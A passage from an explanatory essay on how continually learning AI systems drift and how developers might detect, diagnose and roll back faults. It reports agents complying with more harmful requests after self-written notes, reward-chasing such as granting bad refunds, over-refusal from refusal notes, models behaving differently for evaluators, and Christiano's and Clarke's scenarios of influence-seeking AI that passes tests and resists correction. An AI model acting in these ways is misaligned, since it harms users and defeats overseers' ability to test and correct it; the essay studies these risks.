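An agent that writes its own notes is closer to a commercial product. Zhao and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, complete harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household and store notes on how they had done them. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests and measured the share they carried out. This attack success rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. The increases were often modest, such as from 17% to 23% for Claude on one set of web tasks, but it is very unlikely that all 21 rates would rise by chance.

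A longer prompt can itself confuse a model, so the researchers ran a control. They replaced the notes with extra general instructions of the same length. These are the success rates for harmful web requests, in per cent, when agents went on adding notes as they worked:

| Model | No notes | With notes | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
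| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

GPT-4o behaved less safely the more notes it retrieved, because a note about a finished task describes how to proceed and never when to stop. In the household runs, rates of unsafe behaviour rose sharply at the start and stayed high. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining.

Some of this change reflects greater competence, not less caution. Zhao and colleagues examined the cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 39% of Claude's cases in the household tests, the notes had mainly fixed the format of its output, so that it could finish tasks it had previously botched. The same was true of only 5% of GPT-4o's cases in the web tasks. When agents also received harmful requests during the learning phase, notes about carrying them out increased the harm, while notes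 about refusing them reduced it but made the agents refuse harmless requests as well.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, coined the term "misevolution" for an agent changing itself in harmful ways without an attacker or deliberately bad data. The largest effect they found from an agent's own notes was in a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After it spent three rounds fixing real software faults and writing down strategies, the share of harmful coding requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the requests it stopped refusing still failed.

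Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings. In more than 60% of them, models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had earned good ratings before, even though it now harmed the user or the firm. In one medical case, an agent whose history favoured reassurance told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Without the histories, no model made such a choice. However, the researchers wrote the histories to mislead, so the test shows that misleading memories can cause harmful choices, but not how often real memories are misleading.

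A simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, run on Qwen2.5-72B, was closer to ordinary use. The agent stayed safe until about round 60, then abruptly got worse. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it plausible, based on the mathematics of dynamical systems, that AI systems that learn may react strongly to tiny differences in experience and settle into one of several stable patterns depending on where they start. The refund case fits this idea, but it is one simulated run.

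Self-training produced a steadier decline in safety. Shao and colleagues examined one method in which a model invents coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. They measured safety every 10 steps over a 200-step run and found that it fell gradually, though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Some of the models tested were base models, which developers had not yet trained as assistants, so they had less safety training to lose. The clearer case is an agent that operates a computer, which stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing sites after it trained on its own failures.

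Their results for other parts of an agent are harder to interpret as drift. When agents wrote their own software tools and reused them on a sensitive task, the outcome was unsafe 65.5% of the time on average, but the researchers had no earlier state to compare this with. An automatic search for a better workflow cut refusals of harmful coding requests from 36.3% to 5.6% without changing the model. The new workflow generated three answers and tended to pick the most detailed, which was sometimes the most dangerous.

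### An agent in business for three weeks

Few published experiments have tested an agent among real people for weeks. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, describes one in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to cut prices and give away goods. It gradually abandoned its goal of making a profit, set prices to zero, approved unsuitable purchases, bought a live fish, and went broke. The study classifies 56 of its 695 cases as "accumulated behavioral drift", in which an agent moves away from its role or from what its user wants over repeated interaction.

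The vending business is the closest of these examples to real use, because its customers were people who wanted free snacks for their own reasons. It is also the weakest experiment, because it had only one agent and no comparison group. Customers might have persuaded a new copy of the agent to give away the same things on its first day, in which case the agent was gullible from the start. A test would have been to give a new copy the requests from the third week and see whether it made the same decisions.

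## What continual updating does to each step of a correction

The coding firm in the earlier example found its fault by comparing version 8 with version 7. Suppose it later stops releasing versions. Instead, it trains its assistant on customers' reactions and deploys a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer. It tests the model thoroughly on the first day and runs only a few quick checks after that. Customers like programs that don't crash, so at some point the training begins to reward code that catches errors and discards them. After 30 days, a customer finds that some orders have gone missing. By then the firm has deployed 144 checkpoints, and it has to go through the same five steps as before.

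### The tested model is no longer in use

The firm's thorough tests apply to a model that customers stopped using after five hours. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to a half-life, since every round of learning can make an evaluation a less accurate description of the live system. In two of its scenarios, an assistant for programmers changes without any attacker being involved. In one, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with the assistant for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them than it was when evaluators tested it. In the other, users object when the assistant refuses their requests, most of them with good reason, and a model trained to satisfy them gradually refuses less. The word "half-life" suggests a smooth decline, but nobody has measured one in a commercial product, and the simulated customer service agent behaved well for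 about 60 rounds before it began granting bad refunds.

The firm still has the first day's checkpoint and could compare the live model with it at any time. Such comparisons are rare even in research. Li and colleagues reviewed other work on updating driving planners and found none that tests a series of weight updates against the planner already in service. The benchmarks they compared with their own also don't repeat the training with a different random seed, so those benchmarks can't separate the effect of update order from ordinary variation between training runs.

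A drift limit is the most direct remedy. The firm chooses a measure D of how far the current model has moved from the tested one, sets a tolerance δ, and lets the model learn as long as D ≤ δ. At the limit, learning stops until somebody has tested the model again. Bach and colleagues describe a similar condition for training, a "safety basin" of possible weights that the model must not leave at any step, even if it would have returned by the end. They did not enforce this directly because measuring the drift means testing the model's safety after nudging its weights in several directions, which takes a lot of computation during training, and because one can't tell from a breach which training examples caused it.

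The choice of measure probably matters more than the tolerance. A limit on how far the weights move would be easy to check, but in the MIT experiment an edit to 0.016% of a small model's weights raised its maths score sixfold. A limit on behaviour covers only behaviour that someone tests. A limit on discarded errors would have stopped the coding assistant in time, but on the first day nobody had thought to count them.

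*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, describes a softer version, in which drifting costs the model something during training. Leaving out an optional term, the training minimises

L = L_pref + λR

Here L_pref is low when the model satisfies people's current preferences, R grows as its behaviour moves away from that of earlier approved models, and λ sets how much R counts. A large λ keeps the model close to its tested behaviour but slows its learning. The firm must also choose which earlier model to use as the anchor. If it always uses last week's, the assistant can drift away from the tested model in small steps, like the six versions that each passed a two-point rule.

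Ideally a developer would test the system after every update, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible when updates are frequent and differ between users. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assuring the safety of AI systems over time, proposes a register of how long each piece of test evidence remains valid, so that a developer doesn't have to keep running every test. Any material improvement changes the system, so the developer then has to make and test a revised safety claim. *R-BED* presents its intervals and thresholds as illustrations without empirical support.

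Another remedy, which engineers have built for physical machines, divides the system into a part that learns and a part that stays fixed. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) pairs a learning controller, the "student", with a verified one, the "teacher". When the student's actions can't keep the machine safe, the teacher takes over and steers it towards the centre of a safe region. The student resumes control once the machine is close enough to that centre, measured as eᵀPe ≤ δ, where e lists how far the machine is from the centre in position, speed and similar quantities, P weights those distances, and δ is the threshold. The method works because engineers can write down the safe region as a formula.

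Nobody has such a formula for a conversation or a computer program. It is also unclear where to divide a language model, because the same weights hold its skills and its refusals. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* raises as an open question whether researchers could build in modules of core beliefs that learning leaves unchanged. A fixed filter outside the model is available now, but according to Pacchiardi and colleagues, a monitor calibrated on the released model may miss new kinds of failure as the model changes, and raise alarms about inputs that the model has since learned to handle.

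### Noticing a fault without a release date

In April 2025, OpenAI used the date of the latest GPT-4o update to find the cause of the model's flattery. The coding firm's customers have no such date, because on each of the 30 days their assistant was almost the same as the day before.

Faults are even harder to notice if the firm trains a separate set of weights for each customer. A fault in one copy then produces one complaint, which support staff may well dismiss. In 2025, Anthropic had trouble telling real faults from ordinary complaints, even though its customers shared the same models. The number of separate copies could be very large. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* considers scenarios in which half of all adults have an assistant that keeps learning about their lives, or every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute.

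One remedy is for the developer to test the live system at short, regular intervals. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) gives a reason to keep the intervals short. Researchers had usually tested a learning model only after it finished each new task. Testing throughout the learning process revealed a "stability gap", in which performance on old tasks dropped sharply when the model began a new one and then recovered, often before the usual test. The study recommends continual evaluation for safety-critical uses despite the extra computing time.

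Frequent testing takes more computing and also produces more false alarms. A test that wrongly reports a problem once in every 20 runs will raise about seven false alarms over 144 checkpoints, and staff who have investigated several of those may not take the next one seriously. A stricter threshold for raising an alarm would reduce the false alarms but let more small faults through.

The system may also adapt to the tests, especially if it learns from every exchange, including those with testers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that a model could learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask and be more cautious with them than with ordinary users. A developer can partly prevent this by testing a copy of the system and then deleting the copy, so the live system doesn't learn from the test. But if the developer releases only checkpoints that pass,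 it will tend over time to select models that do well on those particular tests. The developer can write new tests, but these have no past results to compare with.

Memory makes realistic testing harder. Testers can invent as many notes as a real assistant builds up in several months, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses doubt that invented notes can imitate the long chains of cause and effect in real work. Copies of real customers' assistants would be more realistic, but testers would then handle private notes. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Georgetown University law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) raises the same privacy concern about continuously monitoring individual users' systems.

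Readable memory is the other main remedy. If a system stores what it learns as text, a person or another model can inspect the notes, and the developer can filter the notes as well as what users type. This would catch a note such as "this project prefers quiet error handling". But in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, notes about harmless tasks made agents more likely to carry out harmful requests, so a reviewer might have found nothing to object to.

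The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative places more hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. If researchers could identify the internal features that produce refusals, a developer could check for those features after each batch of updates and perhaps find damage before the model's behaviour changed. Current interpretability methods are designed for a model that stays fixed, and the Initiative acknowledges that tools for following a feature through millions of updates don't exist yet.

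A firm can take a simpler approach without waiting for new tools by keeping a small random group of customers on the first day's model, as in an A/B test that never ends. If the other customers start to report more lost data than this group does, the model's continued learning is the likely cause. The coding firm would still have to measure lost data, because the faulty assistant would look better on the firm's usual measures.

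### Finding the cause among 144 checkpoints

The firm's engineer knows that the first day's model is good and the latest checkpoint is bad. She tests checkpoint 72 on the same 200 programming tasks she used on version 8. If checkpoint 72 discards too many errors, the fault arose in the first half of the month, and otherwise in the second. Each test roughly halves the number of candidates, which starts at 144, so she needs at most eight tests. Programmers use the same method, called bisection, to find the change that broke a piece of software.

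Bisection works only if the firm has kept the checkpoints and has a test for the fault. The fault must also persist once it appears. If it comes and goes, like the temporary losses in the stability gap, a good result at checkpoint 72 doesn't rule out an earlier problem, and the search may end at the wrong checkpoint. A fault that grows slowly has no first bad checkpoint, so the search can only find where the count crosses a threshold the engineer has chosen.

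If the search ends at checkpoint 61, the engineer knows that the assistant got worse during one five-hour window, whereas the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew had combined several changes to training. But if the firm has as much usage as Cursor, that window may still contain billions of tokens from customers' sessions. The window may also not contain the whole cause, because checkpoint 61 may have added only a final small change after 60 rounds that all rewarded programs for not crashing.

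The search would be narrower still if the firm logged the data, reward settings, surrounding code and test results for every update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that regulators require such logs. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of AI models that predict how an environment will change, similarly recommends that developers record the origins of each model and its data, and test safety-critical behaviour even after local changes. It warns that one successful update is not evidence that later ones will be safe.

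With a log, the engineer might find that on the thirteenth day a colleague changed how the reward treats a program that stops with an error. To test whether that change caused the problem, she could go back to checkpoint 60 and repeat one round of training without it, which takes about five hours. The same experiment on a major release, with weeks of training behind it, would take much longer. Frequent checkpoints can therefore make diagnosis easier, as long as somebody keeps them and the records.

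Diagnosing a stored memory is easier because the lessons are separate entries. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) describes a way to find harmful entries. The researchers froze an agent's memory partway through a series of tasks, then compared the agent's performance on later tasks with the full memory and with a copy missing one entry, repeating each comparison with five random seeds. In one series of 40 database tasks, the database's structure changed after the twentieth task and the researchers froze the memory after the thirtieth, so it could include notes that were right when the agent wrote them but wrong after the change.

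Checking notes by removing them one at a time takes more runs as the memory grows. Checking all 500 notes in an agent's memory on ten later tasks, with five seeds per task, would take 25,000 runs. The method can also miss a lesson that the agent has written down twice, because removing either copy leaves the other in place.

### Deciding what to give up

The firm's manager could restore the first day's model, but that would discard 30 days of learning along with the fault. The search lets the firm return to checkpoint 60 instead and lose only 17.5 days.

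It might also try to recover what the model learned after checkpoint 61 by training again on the data from that period. But that data consists of customers' reactions to the faulty assistant. Jackson and colleagues note that when the data comes from a different model than the one being trained, training becomes harder and is more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps.

Delaying a rollback sacrifices more improvements under continual updating than with versioned releases. A company that has released version 8 gives up roughly the same improvements whether it goes back to version 7 this week or next week. For the coding firm, each day spent gathering evidence adds another day of learning that a rollback would discard. The manager can avoid this by stopping the learning as soon as she suspects a fault, while leaving the current model in service. A pause sacrifices only the improvements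 the assistant would have made in the meantime, so she needs less evidence to justify it than to justify a rollback.

She can also restrict the assistant without changing its weights. Under *R-BED*, the firm must then state what the restriction covers, how many people remain exposed, who they are and how long it will last. If the fault could do serious harm, the firm must also name a safeguard outside the model and give evidence that it works. In this case, the firm might run a filter that flags discarded errors and withdraw the assistant from projects that handle payments until it has a corrected model.

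Someone must have the authority to carry out these steps. *Towards Safe World Models* says a developer should settle version approval and rollback authority, among other things, in its safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. It also notes that robots sharing a checkpoint can all fail in the same way at once. With about five updates a day, no committee will discuss each one, so the assistant keeps learning unless someone intervenes. In a versioned release, the old model stays in service until someone approves the new one.

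Many customers would also object to a rollback. Some users missed GPT-4o even though it was the same for everyone, so people will probably be more attached to an assistant that has spent months learning about them.

### Taking back one lesson

The main advantage of rollback is that nobody has to understand the fault first. That advantage is largely lost if the restored system keeps learning from the same signal. Customers will still prefer programs that don't crash, and if the reward still counts that preference, the assistant may learn to hide errors again within weeks. The firm also has to change the reward or stop the learning, so it needs at least a rough diagnosis before it rolls back.

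A bad memory entry is easy to delete, but its effects may remain if an agent has already copied it into a summary, a cache or another agent's notes. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for removing information from AI systems, distinguishes between deleting a record, suppressing an answer and ending the record's influence on later behaviour.

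A restored part may also work badly with newer ones. tianpan.co's *The Rollback That Couldn't*, a practitioner's blog post, describes a team that restores last week's system prompt after its agent starts inventing refund amounts. The old prompt refers to a tool that another team has since renamed, and under it the agent treats notes written under the newer prompt as instructions from the user. The agent gets worse because nobody has tested this combination. The post doesn't document a real incident, but the problem is plausible. It recommends versioning prompts, tools and memory together, so that a team can return all of them to the same moment.

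Weights are much harder to correct in part. Researchers call the attempt to remove a particular influence from a trained model machine unlearning. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, training is a procedure A that turns a dataset D into weights θ = A(D). Someone wants the model to forget a part of the data, D_f, and keep the rest, D_r. The ideal result is what training on D_r alone would have produced. An exact method must give the same distribution of models as retraining would, which is a stronger condition than giving the same answers to a list of test questions. Retraining a large model for each request would cost too much, so most methods adjust the existing weights to make the following quantity small:

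J = λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r + γΩ

L_f is low when the model has lost the unwanted material, L_r is low when it still performs well on everything else, and Ω penalizes moving far from the original weights. The other symbols set how much each term counts. In the simplest version, L_f is the usual training loss with its sign reversed, so the procedure makes the model worse at reproducing the unwanted data.

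The coding firm could use the sessions from its five-hour window as D_f. But the next 83 rounds trained on reactions to an assistant that had already changed, and customers in those sessions also rewarded it for hiding errors. Xu and colleagues suggest building a reference by replaying a system's history without the unwanted event, keeping the other inputs the same where possible. Here the firm could keep only some of them the same, because customers would have reacted differently to a different assistant.

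*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) runs adversarial tests that try to extract the removed material from unlearned models, and it reports gaps that standard benchmarks miss. A good benchmark score may therefore not mean that the model can no longer produce the material.

Unlearned material can also come back without an attacker. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies how further training on harmless data restores it. In an earlier experiment, Deeb and Roger made a model forget the business questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and then undid this by training it on unrelated subjects such as chemistry. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes much of the recovery to similar sentence structure in the harmless data and the forgotten material, and less to similar topics. If that is right, varying the wording of the material to be forgotten should make unlearning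 last longer.

This problem is especially serious for a system that learns continually, because further training is part of its ordinary operation. If a developer removes a habit from a fixed model and tests that it is gone, the result holds until the next version. A continual learner could pass the same test on Monday and recover the habit by Friday. Xu and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not establish that removal holds across a system's external stores and later updates. Much of the research is about removing information, such as private or copyrighted text, and a habit like hiding errors might be easier or harder to remove.

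A developer can avoid the need for unlearning by making each update reversible. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests holding back an update until a monitor has approved the output the system would learn from, and predicts that this would reduce the system's ability only a little. The check stops the system from learning anything the monitor recognises as bad. It would not have helped the coding firm, whose monitors had no reason to flag code that ran smoothly.

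Stored snapshots protect against faults that nobody recognised at the time, but the storage they need depends on how many models there are. If a shared model takes up one terabyte, all 144 checkpoints need 144 terabytes, which a large company can easily afford. If the company instead trains 100 megabytes of separate weights for each of 100 million users, one snapshot of everyone's weights takes up 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes). Keeping all 144 would require 1,440 petabytes, though the company could save space by taking snapshots less often or storing only what had changed. Bisection would also take up to eight tests for each affected user, instead of up to eight in total.

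If each user's separate weights form an add-on to a shared model that never changes, the company can remove one user's add-on and return that person to the tested model without affecting anyone else. The user loses everything the assistant had learned, but the company doesn't have to know which lesson was bad.

A developer can repeat part of the original safety training at regular intervals instead of reversing updates. Repeating all of it would be impractical, according to *Beyond Static Models*. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes a small amount of character training, which reinforces the developer's intended personality and values, before the model goes back into service each day. It cites Jackson and colleagues (2026) as an example to follow, apparently referring to Cursor's live retraining. Cursor's published account doesn't mention character training,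 so it is still unknown whether daily character training would preserve a model's values.

*SafeEvolve* (2026) goes further and uses the learning loop itself for safety. Its agents store what they learn from handling risky requests in their prompts, memories and tools, and training then adds it to their weights. This process might also make the agents refuse harmless requests, as notes about refusals did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

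All of these remedies assume that the developer controls how the system learns. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) considers agents that can change their own update rule or the range of things they can learn. Such an agent might not respond to corrective training as its developer expects, so the paper argues that safety analysis should cover the agent's learning mechanism as well as its present behaviour.

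### The case that continual updating speeds correction

Some researchers think systems that keep learning may be easier to correct. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual reinforcement learning, argues that fixed models are not safer, because as the world changes they either get worse or need people to step in, and both carry risks. Governments also keep changing their safety rules, and a system that keeps learning might adapt to a new rule without being retrained from scratch.

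Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a possible virtuous cycle in which developers monitor a live system, investigate possible failures, and use the results to improve both the training and the judges that score the system's behaviour. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that quick retraining could fix a problem more robustly than adding a line to the system prompt. xAI's repeated additions to Grok's prompt support this. But the same post leaves open whether methods that efficiently teach a system new skills will also teach it better values, and Google DeepMind calls continual learning for large agents a mostly open problem.

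Cursor provides the best practical evidence. When its coding agent learned to make invalid tool calls, the company counted those calls as failures in the reward, and the next rounds of training discouraged them. A company that releases a new model every few months might have lived with the fault or patched it with instructions until the next release. Jackson and colleagues don't say how long either of their two faults lasted before anyone noticed. The five-hour cycle therefore shows only how fast the company can retrain, and the whole correction may have taken much longer. OpenAI, which used fixed versions, restored an earlier GPT-4o about five days after the faulty update began.

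Cursor's speed comes from making small releases often, which a developer can do while still freezing each version. The advantage in diagnosis also depends on frozen versions, because bisection needs stored checkpoints that don't change during testing. A system that changes its weights in the middle of a conversation has no fixed versions unless its developer takes snapshots. It could in principle respond to a correction at once, which would help a user who wanted to change how their own assistant behaves. For a fault that affects everyone, frequent, tested versions seem to offer most of the benefit.

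*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says companies may plausibly do something like this with their most flexible learners, keeping the learning system mostly for internal use and releasing tested snapshots to the public. The post is unsure how likely this is. The scenario assumes that regulators don't object to a large gap between internal and public systems, and that open models create no competitive pressure. But the post expects open-model developers to release learners without limits once continual learning is widespread, and warns that companies may follow if those systems are much more capable.

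### Changes that regulators approve in advance

Regulators usually approve a product as it is on a given day and ask for a new approval after an important change. A product that learns in use might need new approvals all the time. European and American lawmakers have both dealt with this by letting companies describe certain changes in advance.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applications or assesses people's credit, will have to pass a conformity assessment before selling it and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires reducing the risk that such a system's biased outputs become inputs for its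 later operation.

A December 2022 law lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance for devices with AI, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The plan could require each retrained version to find at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test images. The maker could then release any version that met this condition without a new application.

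These rules work much like legally binding drift limits, and like those limits they suit only a company that can say beforehand what will change and how to measure it. The makers of the stroke program know what a correct answer is. The coding firm never planned for its assistant to hide errors and had no test for it. Most general-purpose chatbots also fall outside both sets of rules, unless a company builds one into a high-risk product or a medical device.

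Parts of the AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to general-purpose models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning would make the amount of computing power used in training a poorer guide to a model's abilities, because the model could gain new ones through use after its initial training. There could also be at least as many different models as users, and an audit of the original model would not cover them.

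*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) reports a preliminary consensus among vehicle regulators against letting vehicles learn after sale, because this was incompatible with existing approval rules and safety expectations. Two cars of the same type could behave differently after driving in different places. The study supports some learning after sale, such as to improve how a product interacts with its users, but only if this does not affect their safety.

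Where learning is allowed, the law also has to settle who must correct a fault. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of an insurance agent who, over time, unintentionally teaches a specialised AI tool to discriminate illegally against clients. One company built the underlying model and took care to prevent discrimination, and another adapted it for the insurance industry. The agent caused the change but is probably the least able of the three to detect or reverse it. With a fixed model, the company that knows most about it usually controls how it behaves. Continual learning would move some of that control to users, who would rarely have the old checkpoints, tests or expertise needed for a correction.

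## Gradual failure stories and the point at which correction stops working

The coding firm could still roll back its model after 30 days because a customer complained, the old checkpoints still worked and a manager had the authority to use them. Some accounts of AI catastrophe describe a whole society gradually losing the ability to notice and reverse such mistakes. The best-known is Paul Christiano's two-part essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano thought failure would probably not match the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, and he wrote the essay to describe an alternative.

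### When the measurements keep improving

Part I depends on some goals being easier to measure than others. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, because it can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't learn this way how to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether he decided well. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap by letting people search a huge number of strategies for any goal they can measure. For example, a police force wants people to be safe, but it can only measure complaints and how secure people say they feel. AI would improve both figures, eventually by hiding the police's failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens.

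For a while, people in this story recognise such problems, find better measures and restrict the worst abuses, much as Cursor changed its reward when Composer learned to avoid risky edits. But the world becomes too complex for people to keep making these repairs by reasoning, so they hand the work to AI systems that also learn by trial and error and pursue something measurable. Eventually "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals" oppose any large repair. There may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong. Reform movements form but push in the wrong directions, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

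A "gradual" failure could still be fast. In the comments under the essay, Christiano conceded that the period in which people could still act might look short to an onlooker, because he expected AI to speed up everything else too. He guessed that a takeover by force might follow about a year after things went badly wrong. On that timeline, a developer that released one version a year would have about one release in which to notice the problem.

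In a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Christiano told Daniel Filan why people would find it hard to take work back from AI. They might have no other way of doing it nearly as efficiently, and they might not know whether things were going well. If there were 100 billion AI systems of human ability and 10 billion people, the systems could also simply stop people from taking the work back. "Over time, eventually, you're not going to be able to roll back those changes," he said. He meant the handing over of work, which reinstalling last year's model would not undo. He compared humanity to a rich person whose instructions somehow never lead to anything and who can't find out whom to hold responsible.

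### Systems that behave well until it is too late

Part II is about AI systems that seek influence, as a corrupt official does. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence and understands its situation would score well because good scores keep it in use. A test for whether a system seems honest and helpful would favour it too, and a careless test could make matters worse by teaching it how to seem that way. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that it would by default.

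At first these systems gain influence by being useful. Occasionally one fails openly, as when an automated company disappears with its customers' money, and people deal with it. If they do this well, they may never see a medium-sized failure alarming enough to prompt a proper solution. In time, society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, the influence-seeking systems have more to gain from a catastrophe than from good behaviour. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. A few systems fail, and the disruption puts others into situations unlike their training, so they fail too. Afterwards people can't get rid of the systems that remain.

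Keeping old versions does little to prevent this, because there is no complaint or bad test result to make the developer roll back. The coding firm's search through 144 checkpoints needed a test that some of them failed, but every checkpoint of a system like this would pass. If the tendency had arisen early in training, the older versions would have it too. Continual updating adds some danger, because the tendency could appear after the last thorough test. But a system that hides its aims would pass a thorough test anyway, so the release format makes only a small difference before the breakdown.

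The choice between versioned releases and continual updating affects how a failure spreads. A versioned release puts the same weights everywhere at once, so a shock that makes one copy fail will probably affect the others. Systems that learn locally become different from one another, so some might keep working. These differences give only partial protection, because in Christiano's story failures also spread between quite different systems, and copies that learn from similar rewards may develop the same weakness.

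The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that the breakdown would happen. He argued in the comments that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would police each other. He pointed out that society might not recover if every world leader launched a coup at the same time, but that this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that such failures don't need much coordination, and gave the example of the many Chinese military commanders who became warlords in the same period. Ngo later reread Christiano's essay and lowered his confidence in Part II, partly because it doesn't distinguish shocks that society can recover from from those it can't. This is a serious gap, because the story depends on a point of no return and the essay gives no way of telling how close it is.

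### Disempowerment without a faulty model

In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described how people could lose control gradually, without a sudden breakdown or a system that seeks power. As Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AI replaces people's labour and then their part in economic decisions. AI-made material floods culture and may exploit people's weaknesses. Governments become efficient bureaucracies run by AI, with no real place for democratic participation. Institutions keep working but slowly stop serving people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version in which small disruptions gradually weaken society until a critical event sets off a sudden catastrophe.

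A gradual failure doesn't require a fault in any particular model. If an AI does the work of a tax office's clerks accurately and cheaply, there is no bad release to withdraw. The harm comes from no longer needing the clerks, and rolling back from version 8 to version 7 wouldn't undo it, because version 7 would have replaced them too.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, casts doubt on the idea that everyone would lose control in this way. It argues that people would still own the capital that earns the income, governments could tax any wages AI systems received, and heads of states and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. It predicts that power would end up with a small number of people unless the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers didn't intend. If a few people did hold power, one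 of them could still order a rollback, but that person would be benefiting from the existing system.

### Clarke's five mechanisms

Society can recover from a bad period as long as it can still change course. Christiano's essay explains little about why society might lose that ability. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, proposes five mechanisms that could make the failure described in Part I of that essay permanent: short-term incentives, regulatory capture, genuine ambiguity, dependency, and opposition from the AI systems themselves.

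Clarke illustrates short-term incentives with a police chief who knows that a predictive algorithm treats some groups unfairly but keeps it, because without it her department would report more crime and her career would suffer. Companies and governments may face the same pressure to use AI that will leave all of them worse off in the long run. Keeping an old version in storage doesn't relieve that pressure. In April 2025, OpenAI passed over the models before GG to keep its gains in mathematics and coding. Versioned releases might help rivals who already want to hold back together, because an agreement to use nothing newer than a named, tested model is easier to check than one about systems that change daily.

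Regulatory capture means that people who profit from a system persuade those who are supposed to control it to side with them. Clarke cites the $17 million that Facebook spent lobbying the US government as it considered new rules in 2019. If a company has archived its models, an independent regulator could demand them and test them, but a captured regulator wouldn't ask for them.

Stored versions help most when it is unclear whether something has gone wrong. Clarke expects honest disagreement about whether AI-run institutions are serving people well, because the figures that AI improves will all look good, while people who sense a problem will have no figures to point to. A tester can produce some by giving an old version and the new one the same requests, as the coding firm's engineer did with versions 7 and 8.

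The comparison doesn't show which answers are better, though. Judging that requires a measure that the system wasn't trained to improve. Clarke describes a similar case that didn't involve AI. American police departments track crime with a system called CompStat, and its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80%, but outsiders had a second measure from interviews, in which officers said the real fall was about 40%.

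Some harms also develop too slowly to show up in a comparison of answers. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) gives the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. A test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal what lead did to people. A chemist who compared leaded petrol with the old, unleaded kind would have seen only that the engine ran worse on the old one.

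Clarke illustrates dependency by imagining research showing that using electricity will make the distant future worse. People might modify the network or dispute the findings, but they would hardly give up electricity. They could become just as dependent on AI, and if it did the work of most doctors and lawyers, they would probably close most medical and law schools. With stored versions, a government that distrusts its current system could switch to an older one instead of giving up AI. But it would then depend on the older one, and would have no more trained doctors than before. Clarke compares dependence on AI to early farming, which may have made people less healthy. Farming communities grew too large to return to hunting and gathering, and had probably forgotten how.

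Opposition could be mild. Clarke imagines an AI police service that has to minimise complaints by the end of each day and so gives better protection to people who don't file any. A more general system with longer-term goals might divide people's attention across different issues, making it harder for them to act together, or cut funding for research into better AI. People could use a frozen copy to check the newer system's claims, because the copy has learned nothing since it was saved. It would have to be capable enough to spot false claims, and people would still need control of the computers it runs on.

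A comment in the LessWrong discussion *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* argues that gradual disempowerment is just the kind of problem that corrigible systems, which stay open to correction, would solve. Such systems would remove the fifth mechanism, but the police chief would still have her reasons not to correct anything.

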